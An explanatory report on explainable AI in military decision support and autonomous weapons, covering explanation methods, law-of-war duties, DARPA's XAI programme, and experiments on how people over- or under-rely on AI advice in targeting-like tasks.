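# Explainable AI in the military: what ethics requires of decision support and autonomous weapons

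## What it means to explain a military AI system, and to whom

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods for explaining an AI system's behaviour in ways people can understand. It matters to armed forces because many of the systems they now buy learned their task from examples, and even engineers cannot directly see why such a system gave one output rather than another. The field owes much of its visibility to DARPA, the US military's research agency. Writers disagree about how much explanation a responsible force needs. Some argue that using a weapon nobody can explain is wrong in itself, while others argue that a crew who know how their system behaves can manage without explanations.

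The same object recogniser can support an analyst's decisions or guide an autonomous weapon. It is a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which engineers tune on labelled pictures until the function gives the right labels. Given a frame of drone video, it returns a label with a score, such as "armoured vehicle, 0.91". An intelligence unit might run it over hours of footage. Whenever the score passes a threshold, a box appears on the screen, and an analyst looks at the vehicle, checks it against other reports, and passes the detection on or discards it. The same network could also be installed on a munition. If an operator launches the munition towards a stretch of road and jamming cuts the radio link, the network's output steers the munition into whatever scores high enough.

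The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for the law of war, notes that target-recognition software of this type can serve in both roles. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless treats the two uses separately, because objections to one kind of military AI often don't apply to another.

A network that identifies armoured vehicles needs to be explained differently in a decision-support tool than in an autonomous munition. An analyst using the tool wants to know why the network marked a particular vehicle, such as whether the score is high because of a turret or because the vehicle is driving in a convoy. She needs the explanation while she can still compare it with what she sees. Once a munition loses its communications link, nobody can read an explanation from it. The people who build, approve and launch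 it therefore need to know beforehand what the network tends to label as an armoured vehicle and what it confuses with one. An explanation can also come afterwards, for example to whoever asks why the munition hit a bus.

### Advice, weapons and the loop

A decision-support system gives people information or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Militaries have used such systems since the 1970s, and the early ones followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. For example, a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same answer for the same input, and anyone can check the formula. Arthur Holland Michel's ICRC report, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, contrasts these older tools with ones that learn. A learned system identifies a missile by scoring how closely an object matches the things that people labelled "missile" in the training data,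 without using a written definition.

Holland Michel adds that learned systems may give different outputs for the same input. That is true of some, such as language models that pick words partly at random. A trained image classifier normally gives the same picture the same label, but a slight change in the picture, such as a little dust or a lower sun, can change the label.

Systems that leave the final decision to a person differ widely in how much they leave that person to judge. One system identifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. Another, in an example from the ICRC, predicts with 85 per cent confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank which poses a threat, and recommends striking it with long-range artillery. The second output combines an identification, a judgement of threat and a choice of weapon, each of which a different person might once have made. Holland Michel warns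 that the human's role can then shrink to approving or rejecting a finished plan. An explanation of the identification alone would not cover the judgement of threat or the choice of weapon.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI gives essentially this definition, and the US Department of Defense uses a similar one. The definition doesn't mention AI, and the philosopher Nathan Wood observes in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that many autonomous weapons have been in service for decades and contain little AI or none. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the radio emissions of radar stations and jammers. Close-in guns, which shoot down incoming missiles at short range, rely mainly on an object's speed and heading. Someone who knows the rule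 such a weapon follows already has the explanation, and only has to learn what the rule will lead the weapon to do in a given place.

People also sort systems by what a human can do while the system runs. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself, but a person can override it. With a human off the loop, nobody takes part while the system operates. One weapon can move between these arrangements in a single flight. The munition above had a human on the loop while its operator could call it off, and went off the loop when the jamming began.

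### Opacity, and what an explanation does not supply

A system is opaque when people don't know how its inputs become its outputs. Wood distinguishes opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when it has so many interacting parts that no human could feasibly work through them, though it would be possible in theory. Opacity in principle is a real barrier to understanding, and Wood expects it in systems that learn, since even the designer can't fully track what the system learned from its training or how it gets from there to a particular output.

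The line between the two kinds of opacity is less firm than it looks. An engineer can inspect every weight in a neural network and repeat the arithmetic for a given image step by step, but she can't translate that arithmetic into things a person reasons with, like tracks and turrets. Researchers who reverse-engineer networks have found patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, so part of what looked unknowable may turn out to be just very hard to work out. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, takes roughly this view in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). He expects the "blackness" of the box to diminish but admits that it is unclear how far it already has. Both kinds of opacity feel the same to an operator with ten seconds to decide.

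Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating explainability as if it included several other desirable properties. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, lists explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability as dimensions of transparency, and notes that people understand the term in various ways. In this report, transparency is the broad aim that people can find out what a system does, on what data, how well and why, and explainability is the part of that aim that concerns why.

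Predictability is the ability to say what a system will do given certain inputs or conditions, with or without knowing why. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2020) paired it with understandability, so that AI should do what people expect of it and for reasons they can understand. His example of a drone that maps tunnels by itself shows that these are separate demands. Engineers may know exactly how the drone responds to a fork or a dead end, and it may rarely fail, but the people who send it in still can't know what it will do because they don't know what is in the tunnels.

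Wood replies that the same holds for a soldier on the same mission, and that the useful question is whether we can predict what the system will do *if* it meets a given situation. This seems right, and it makes the tunnel drone seem much less alarming. But it doesn't settle the matter for a learned recogniser, which may have to identify an object from any angle, in any season and however muddy it is. Wood accepts that no training can cover all these cases.

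Reliability is how often a system does its job correctly under stated conditions. If the recogniser labels 97 of 100 test images correctly, it is fairly reliable on images like those. But we can't tell from that figure which images it will get wrong, or how well it will work in snow. A score of 0.91 on a single vehicle can be read as a 91 per cent chance of being right only if engineers have checked that the scores match how often the recogniser is right. A system can also be predictable but quite unreliable, like a recogniser that calls every city bus an armoured carrier. It is more worrying when a system performs well on average but has rare failures that nobody expects. When UNIDIR released a later study of data problems in autonomous systems, its author, Holland Michel, described their failure modes as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

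Perhaps the strongest practical reason to explain a system that already performs well is that it may give right answers in tests for wrong reasons, and the same reasoning may later produce a disastrous answer. Boothby raises this problem as a question for lawyers. In 2017, an image recogniser that seemed able to identify horses was found to have learned to look for a copyright tag that happened to appear on the horse photographs. Its test results were good as long as the test photographs carried the tag too. An explanation that pointed to the corner of the picture, where the tag was, would have exposed the problem at once.

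Traceability, finally, is the ability to reconstruct which data, model version and human decisions led to an outcome. A good log might record that a particular version of the network gave a particular frame a score of 0.91 at 14:03, and that a named officer approved the strike four minutes later. Such a log would be very useful to an inquiry, but it would not explain why the network gave the frame that score.

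These properties all depend on more than the machine. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) sums up the institute's earlier work by noting that predictability and understandability are neither static nor universally measurable. They depend on who is trying to understand the system and on the environment in which it operates. A commander would therefore learn little from a factory certificate that a system is "explainable".

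### How the main methods work

The most direct way to explain a model is to build an interpretable one, which is simple enough that a person can follow its actual computation. For example, a points table might give a vehicle three points for tracks, four for a turret, and two for military radio emissions, and flag it at six points or more. Anyone can redo the sum, which is exactly how the model reached its answer. Images are harder because the system must first detect features such as the turret. One compromise is the concept bottleneck model, in which a network scores named concepts such as "turret" and a simple rule combines the scores. People can inspect the rule, but they usually can't follow how the network detects a turret.

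Other methods leave the opaque model unchanged and explain its output afterwards. These post hoc explanations should be judged on whether they are faithful, meaning that each describes what actually produced the output.

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, also called a saliency map. The software estimates how much the score would change if each small part of the image changed slightly, then colours the most influential parts red. If the red area is on a copyright tag, an engineer has found a fault. If it is on the vehicle, the map can still mislead her, because it shows which pixels influenced the score but not what the network detected in them.

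LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, assigns weights to features by experiment. For an image it goes like this:

1. Divide the image into patches.
2. Make a few hundred copies, each with some patches greyed out at random.
3. Run the opaque model on every copy and record the scores.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum that predicts the score from which patches are visible, giving more importance to copies close to the original.

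The weights in that sum are the explanation. They describe a simple model that approximates the original model for images similar to the one being explained, and the approximation may be poor. An image of another vehicle needs a new explanation.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the score among the features using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings according to each member's contribution. In an invented example, a recogniser gives a score of 0.10 when it has no information about a vehicle, 0.40 from the heat of its engine alone, 0.60 from the turret alone, and 0.95 from both. Adding heat raises the score by 0.30 if it comes first and by 0.35 if it comes after the turret, so heat gets the average, 0.325. The turret adds 0.50 or 0.55, and gets 0.525. The two shares add up to 0.85, the gap between 0.10 and 0.95, and this property is the method's main attraction.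 With twenty features there are over a million combinations to try, so in practice software usually estimates the shares or uses the model's structure to shorten the calculation. Someone also has to decide how to represent "no information about the turret" in a photograph of a turret, perhaps with a grey patch or an average of other vehicles, and the shares change with the choice.

Many people who ask for explainable military AI have feature weights of this sort in mind. In *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2026), an essay on The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website, Nicholas Carroll imagines a system that rates a vehicle "hostile with 95% confidence". An explainable version would also show which features contributed to the rating, such as the vehicle's movements, radio emissions and recent locations. Carroll grants that such explanations may be imperfect, but thinks they would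 still let a commander compare the model's assumptions with his own understanding of the situation. If most of the 95 per cent came from recent location, the commander would learn that the rating was based on little more than where the vehicle had been.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, without the long straight shape on the roof, the score would have fallen to 0.40, below the threshold. An analyst can use this to decide where to look next. Designers have to restrict the search to changes that could occur in reality, because the smallest change that flips a neural network's answer is often a slight alteration to scattered pixels that a person wouldn't notice.

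Written reasons are the most natural format for a reader and the easiest to overrate. MYCIN, a research system from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules that had contributed to a diagnosis, and that list came from the computation itself. A modern language model can write a far more fluent paragraph about why a vehicle looks hostile, but fluency is no evidence that the paragraph matches what produced the hostile rating.

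### The rules that people have to apply

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, imposes duties on people. The ICRC repeated in a 2025 submission to the UN that the duty to comply falls on the humans who use a system, not on the system itself. Four of its rules matter for what follows.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan and decide on attacks to do everything feasible to avoid incidental harm to civilians, or at least to minimise it. Weapons review, under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that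 develops or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

The recogniser's label bears mostly on distinction, and settles that only partly, because an armoured vehicle may be an ambulance. The label doesn't help with proportionality, since even a perfect explanation of why the network identified a tank would leave out the family in the house next door. The ICRC therefore doubts that a commander who relies on a single system's output has met the duty to assess the information available from all sources.

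### Who is asking

Spazian and colleagues describe the human part in the use of force as spread along a chain of people, from political leaders and developers to commanders and operators, and much of the chain does its work long before an attack. Others come in afterwards. Applied to the recogniser, their questions look like this:

| Who | When | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | During development, and after a failure | Which parts of the image drive the score, and which of them shouldn't? |
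| Weapons reviewer | Before adoption | Do the tests show how it will behave where we mean to use it, and is that use lawful? |
| Commander | Before a mission | Where can I rely on it, and what does it confuse? |
| Operator or analyst | While it runs | Should I accept this output? |
| Investigator | After an incident | Why did it give that label, and could anyone have foreseen it? |
| People harmed | After an attack | Why did you attack us, and who answers for it? |
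| Public | At any time | What do our forces use, and how often does it go wrong? |

Wood thinks explanations chiefly serve the designer and the engineer who has to find out what went wrong. Even someone who doubts that explanations help on the battlefield can accept that they help designers and engineers. LIME weights and heat maps suit these readers because they have time, training and thousands of examples to compare.

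The reviewer's position is harder. Boothby argues that a commander may assume that any system the state issues is lawful to use within its written limits, whether it gives advice or attacks on its own. This is fair to commanders, who can't audit software in the field, but it places the whole burden on people further up the chain. If the reviewer approved the recogniser on test scores alone, everyone after her relies on a judgement made without an explanation. Boothby suggests that states set thresholds of trustworthiness for different uses, higher where an error would be worse, and have testers measure systems against them, but he leaves largely open how to measure trustworthiness.

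Investigators want to know why the system behaved as it did, and whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated its effects and took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm. Spazian and colleagues point out that if testing gave an armed force no specific reason to expect a certain failure, it is hard to blame anyone for not preventing it. But everyone knows that autonomous systems fail somehow, and perhaps that is reason enough to anticipate harm. Better explanations before deployment would make some failures foreseeable, which would make it easier to hold people responsible for them.

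People harmed by an attack need a plain account of what the attackers took them for, on what grounds, and who made the decision, rather than a heat map. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* starts from civilian law, where rules on automated data processing already impose duties of this kind, both as a requirement on systems and as part of the response to people those systems harm. The group, named after the treaty provision on weapons review, wants a comparable legal requirement for autonomy in weapons that would rule out some systems. The public has a more general claim to an explanation. Carroll cites the Australian Defence Force's ethics doctrine, under which leaders must be able to justify decisions to subordinates, peers and the Australian public.

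The remaining audience is the operator, who has the least time and the only chance to stop a mistake before it kills someone. The ICRC wants users of decision-support systems to be able to understand and challenge the outputs, and to have enough time to do it. That time is shrinking. Holland Michel reports estimates that the time needed to find and analyse a target could fall from hours to minutes, and from minutes to seconds. Operators can err by accepting an output they could have known to be wrong, which is overreliance, or by rejecting a good one because they distrust the machine. An explanation helps them only if it reduces these errors. It might increase them, since a confidently worded reason for a wrong label can make the label more convincing. Finding out which effect is larger requires experiments that count real operators' mistakes.

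## DARPA's explainable AI programme and what experiments with operators found

DARPA funded many experiments of this kind through its explainable AI programme, which it drew up in 2015 and 2016 and ran from May 2017 to 2021. Each team that built a system had to make it explain itself and find out whether people did anything better with the explanations. Other researchers have tested how people respond to AI advice in tasks much closer to targeting, though mostly without explanations.

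### What DARPA wanted from an explanation

The programme was for end users more than for engineers. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe the end user as someone who depends on a system's recommendations or actions and therefore needs to understand the reasons for them. According to Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, such a user would ask why the system did that and not something else, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Only the questions about why concern a single output, and the others are closer to what a commander asks before a mission.

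DARPA set two test problems, which it called data analytics and autonomy. In the first, an intelligence analyst looks for items of interest in a mass of video, images and text. Software flags some of them, and she has to decide which to report and which to pursue, knowing that many are false alarms. In the second, an operator sends an autonomous system, such as a simulated drone, on a series of missions. According to the programme's official page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, each problem joins a type of machine learning to a job the Department of Defense needs done. Intelligence analysis is paired with classification, and autonomous systems with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

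The analyst gets her explanation while she can still reject the recommendation. The operator gets his in a review after the mission and uses it to decide which tasks to give the system next time. DARPA's descriptions of the two problems don't mention attacks, but the operator is in much the same position as someone who launches an autonomous munition.

Eleven teams tried three technical strategies. The first, deep explanation, means changing a neural network so that it learns features people can name, or training another network to put reasons into words. One such system identified a bird as a downy woodpecker and added that it was black and white with a red spot on its crown. The second strategy was to build interpretable models, and the third was what DARPA called model induction, the approach that LIME takes. DARPA wanted all three because it assumed that the most accurate methods were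 usually the hardest to explain.

A twelfth team, of psychologists, worked out with the Naval Research Laboratory how to tell whether an explanation was any good. They separated several things that people tend to run together:

- **Satisfaction:** does the user find the explanation clear and useful?
- **Understanding:** can she say why the system made a decision, where it is weak, and what it will do next?
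- **Task performance:** does she make better decisions?
- **Trust:** does she rely on the system when she should, and only then?
- **Correction:** can she find the system's errors and fix them?

An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, an analyst may like a heat map but learn nothing from it, or may learn exactly how the recogniser works but still accept its mistakes.

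The experiments compared people who got an explanation with every output, people who got a partial explanation, and people who got none. Another group used a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. This group was necessary because redesigning a model to be explainable may make it perform better or worse, whether or not users see its explanations.

### What came out of it

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided some 1,900 through the experiment in person or by video. The other 10,800 worked through it alone, many on paid crowd-work sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The studies therefore provide a lot of evidence about how people in general use explanations, but little about how soldiers use them.

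Matt Turek, who managed the programme in its last years, listed its main lessons in a 2021 set of slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. He reports that users prefer systems that explain their decisions, but that explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need help. The effort of interpreting an explanation can also make people perform worse. He adds that explanations help more when the AI is wrong and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.

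If that last lesson holds generally, it is the best argument for giving operators explanations, because operators are most useful when the machine is wrong. But Turek states it in a single line with no effect size, and some of the best experiments outside the programme found the opposite.

Other results apply more readily to uses away from the battlefield. A team from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that explained its readings of chest images by showing similar cases from its training data. Radiologists who used it could predict the algorithm's output better than they could predict whether the patient had a collapsed lung. They had learned how the machine behaved, which is what a tester needs, but this didn't mean they would diagnose the patient correctly. At Carnegie Mellon, researchers built a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, which someone has tampered with so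 that a hidden trigger makes them fail. A person using the tool did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020.

Some of the plan failed. DARPA had asked the psychologists for a computational model of explanation that it could check against the experiments. They produced a good description of how explanations work on people, but the computational model was too ambitious to attempt. DARPA had also meant to test all the teams on common problems in the second phase. It decided that it would learn more from variety, so the teams kept working on different tasks, and the laboratory scored how well they had designed their studies. As a result, nobody could say which method was best.

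There may be no single best method of explanation. The programme's managers concluded that different users need different explanations and that no universal solution exists yet. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who worked on one of the teams, also came to believe that explanations have to be closely tailored to the situation. The managers thought that measuring whether an explanation works still needed a lot of research. In some cases, they had seen that training a system to explain itself also made it more accurate.

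### Four designs and no clear winner

*From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes several years of studies by an Oregon State University team on when people would want a given AI to make decisions for them.

The researchers began with a simple strategy game in which an AI agent drives a tank and repeatedly chooses which of four areas to attack. They divided 124 people into four groups. One group saw saliency maps of the scene, and another saw reward bars, which showed what kinds of reward the agent expected from each option. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Participants predicted each of 14 decisions before seeing it, and at the end wrote down how they thought the agent worked.

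Only the people who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than those who saw no explanation. Reward bars helped people predict the agent's next move more than saliency maps did, but the results varied widely from one decision to another in every group. The researchers found no evidence that anyone got better at predicting over two hours. An explanation that helps a person with one decision can evidently be useless to them for the next, even with the same agent.

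The team then wondered whether the agent was the problem. It had learned which actions worked well without learning a model of the game, so there may have been nothing coherent for people to understand. The team built a new agent for a game based on StarCraft 2. This agent chose each move by predicting the results of every possible move and looking several moves ahead. The tree of moves it considered was a faithful explanation because the agent chose by searching it, but the tree was far too big to read, and the screen showed only part of it.

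In a small study, 11 people saw this agent's explanations and 11 saw explanations from an agent that didn't look ahead. The first group made 48 remarks about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanations, and the second made 20. The result was promising, though a remark that draws on an explanation can still be mistaken.

### After-action review for AI

Watching these people, the researchers noticed that they were struggling with something besides the explanations. They had to invent a method for using them. The US Army already had one. In the mid-1970s it devised the after-action review, in which a unit goes over what should have happened, what did happen, and why. Dodge and colleagues adapted it for assessing an AI agent. In an early version, a person worked through a recorded game a few rounds at a time:

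1. Write down what you think should happen in the next three rounds.
2. Watch them, and describe what happened.
3. Say why you think it happened.
4. Look at the agent's explanation, and say why the agent acted as it did.
5. Say what you would change in its decisions.

The researchers then ran a controlled comparison. They asked experienced strategy-game players who knew nothing about AI to find flaws in the agent's reasoning, ten of which the researchers already knew about. All participants had the same explanations, but only half the conditions included the review procedure. Participants who followed the procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for those who did not.

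More reports could just mean more false alarms, so the team also measured recall and precision. Recall is the share of the ten real flaws that a participant found, and precision is the share of the participant's reports that identified real flaws. Both were significantly higher with the review.

This is the programme's most useful result for military purposes. The explanations were identical in both conditions, so the improvement came from what people had to do with them. It isn't clear which step caused it. The researchers thought the most promising step was making people commit to a prediction, so that they would second-guess the agent instead of going along with it, but they didn't test that step separately. They also didn't test the procedure without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed.

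The review also takes time. An evaluator can use it on a recorded test flight and a crew can use it between missions, but an analyst can't use it with only ten seconds to accept or reject a label.

### Reasons for a single recommendation

For the analyst's problem, the experiment to start with is in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). The paper points out that in earlier studies where explanations had improved people's decisions, the AI had usually been much more accurate than the people. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87.0 per cent, and people helped by the AI 74.6 per cent. Anything that made those people agree with the AI more often would have improved their score, and accepting all its answers would have raised it to 87.0 per cent.

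Testing whether explanations help people catch mistakes requires an AI that is about as good as they are and makes different mistakes. Bansal and colleagues arranged this for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people online and ended up with about 100 in each condition. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighting of the words that mattered most in a review or a short written argument for the answer to a logic question.

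In the beer review task, the AI was right 84 per cent of the time and unaided people 82 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, better than either alone. Those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation were right 88 per cent of the time, which was not a significant difference. Explanations brought no significant gain in the other two tasks either.

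On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects cancelled out in the averages. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

On book reviews, by contrast, when the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation did about 5 per cent better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes there easy to spot. After catching a few, people may have learned to be wary of the AI.

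The researchers also read a sample of participants' own accounts of how they had worked. Among those who had seen explanations, 42 per cent mentioned using them, 9 per cent said they used them to skim the text faster, and only 5 per cent said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, which is the purpose of giving an analyst an explanation. The participants were crowd workers paid a few dollars to get through 50 reviews, but an analyst in her sixth hour of watching drone footage also has reasons to skim.

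More people called explanations useful when experts wrote or chose them, but people's decisions were no more accurate. Later work on civilian tasks has been only slightly more encouraging. *Engaging with AI* (2025) measured how well people told good suggestions from bad ones before and after getting extra help, and neither written nor visual explanations made a significant difference.

### Advice in targeting tasks

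The experiments closest to military targeting gave people advice without explanations, so they can't show whether explanations would have helped. However, they show how people treat a recommendation when they have to decide whether something is an enemy, which is the behaviour an explanation would have to improve.

The experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is the most relevant because its participants were future army officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. Each cadet did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with ten or seven seconds to look. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from what the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The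 researchers made the recommendation right or wrong at random. They also told cadets either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that testing was still under way.

The comparison group was 702 civilians who were 25 or younger and had been to university, drawn from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. In the easier rounds, where everyone could see all three features, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent.

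Those percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Training may explain this large difference, as they suggest, but they don't claim to have proved it. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. They scored 52 per cent in the practice rounds, where guessing would give 50, while the cadets scored 77 per cent. People who can do a task have less reason to take advice on it, although the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

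Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, about the same rate as civilians. Ignoring good advice that often would be a serious problem.

That figure probably overstates the problem. The researchers count correct advice as rejected whenever the cadet didn't change her answer. This seems to include cases where her answer was already right, because the figure is based on 516 trials, almost exactly the total number of easier rounds in which cadets should have received AI advice.

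A cleaner measure uses only cases where the person and the AI disagree. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares explanations presented in a chat interface and on a dashboard, in an experiment on detecting intrusions into drones. It uses one score for how far people take the AI's advice when it corrects them, and another for how far they stick to a correct answer when the AI contradicts it. An armed force needs both scores to tell whether an explanation works, because an explanation that merely persuades will raise the first and lower the second.

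Rejecting good advice can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when told it hadn't, while the young civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-judged trust. The cadets' response was sensible given what they knew, but the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other one. Information about testing protects operators only if it is true of the conditions they are working in.

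People deferred far more in the experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The participants, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online, played a drone operator. They saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot said it could be wrong, and its opinions were in fact random.

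When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online. Making the robot more humanlike had only a small effect. People reversed their identification more often if they rated the robot as intelligent or were unsure of their own answer.

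Participants did not have to be soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real targeting. Deferring also made some sense in this task, because once the symbol had gone, people had only a faint memory to set against the answer of a machine they thought was competent. The cadets, however, could compare a wing with a guide. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that this explains the gap, but it fits the book-review finding that people resist a wrong answer when they can see for themselves that it is wrong.

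Some military judgements have no visible right answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a realistic command exercise. Afterwards, the cadets used a five-point scale to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. Their adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians by sacrificing more soldiers, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

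The robot influenced the cadets about as much as the human did. Every cadet got the advice in the same order, and no group answered the question three times without advice, so some of the change in their answers may have come from being asked again. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a human in the loop will judge proportionality independently. The advice came with a stated aim, such as minimising deaths, but the study didn't test whether giving the aim made it more persuasive.

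### When an explanation helps to catch an error

An explanation is most likely to help an analyst if it points to something she can check without the AI. Suppose the recogniser labels a vehicle as armoured and the heat map highlights a long shape on the roof. She can zoom in and see that the shape is a ladder. If the system instead reports that the vehicle's movements resemble those of hostile vehicles, and she can't see the movements or the vehicles it compared them with, she has learned only that the system gave a reason. She may well be more inclined to agree with the system anyway, which is the misplaced confidence that Wood warns of.

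The operator also needs time to check the AI's output. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reviews 20 papers on explainability. Several found that heat maps increased trust and reliance in complex visual tasks, while others found that explanations, especially several at once, slowed people down or gave them more to think about. Greater reliance helps only when the AI is right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of clinical studies, describes one in which explanations improved how clinicians handled both correct and incorrect recommendations. The review also links overreliance to time pressure and to explanations that people found very reassuring. The clinical result shows that explanations can work for trained people in high-stakes jobs, so the crowd-worker results are not conclusive.

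It seems to matter whether an explanation argues for only one answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people often believe a plausible written argument for the AI's answer without examining it closely, and proposes offering such arguments only when the user's trust is low. Bansal and colleagues tried also explaining the AI's second choice whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. In *Engaging with AI*, questions that asked people to reflect on a suggestion prompted them to question the AI's reasoning.

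Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see any advice. That may help, but their participants had already chosen an answer and rated their confidence in it before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it. People need evidence to deliberate about, so in a decision-support tool, keeping the original video on the screen long enough for operators to examine it probably matters at least as much as the explanation beside it.

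The Oregon State procedure is the best available model for reviewing an autonomous weapon. A reviewer could write down what the weapon ought to attack in each recorded trial before looking at what it attacked and why. She would look for faults in the system's general behaviour, without having to decide on a live target.

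## Whether a target classifier must trade accuracy for explanation

Making a classifier explainable may make it less accurate. DARPA assumed that it usually would, and in August 2016 Gunning showed prospective bidders a chart with prediction accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other. Neural networks appear as the most accurate methods and the hardest to explain. Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, appear as the least accurate and the easiest to explain. For a target classifier this would be an unpleasant choice, because lower accuracy means more wrong labels, and some of those labels will lead to attacks.

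The idea behind the chart is plausible. A person can follow a model only if it is fairly small. If telling a tank from a lorry under a tarpaulin requires combining thousands of faint cues, a points table with five entries will miss most of them, while a neural network can use them all.

### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the trade-off a myth. She reprints DARPA's chart and points out that it isn't based on data. Its axes have no units, and it's hard to say what experiment could have produced it, since a fair test would be unlikely to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018. DARPA's slides do label the explainability axis "notional".

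Rudin denies that the trade-off is *necessary*, and her evidence is strongest for data that come as a table of meaningful features. For example, American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program that takes in more than 130 factors, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin reports that three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predict rearrest about as well on records from a Florida county.

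A computer found those rules too. It searched for the list that minimises

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule gets in only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The designer therefore decides in advance how much accuracy she would give up for simplicity, and then finds out whether she has to give up any.

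Rudin argues that such a short list may exist because a finite dataset rarely has a single best model. Many models that work quite differently fit the data about equally well, and the larger and more varied the set of these models is, the more likely it is to include one that people can read. This is a good reason to look for an interpretable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. Rudin only suspects that such large sets are common, and for photographs it isn't clear what a simple model would be.

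She also thinks that tests on a fixed dataset miss much of the benefit of readable models. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on the same data. Because the team could read its models, it found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

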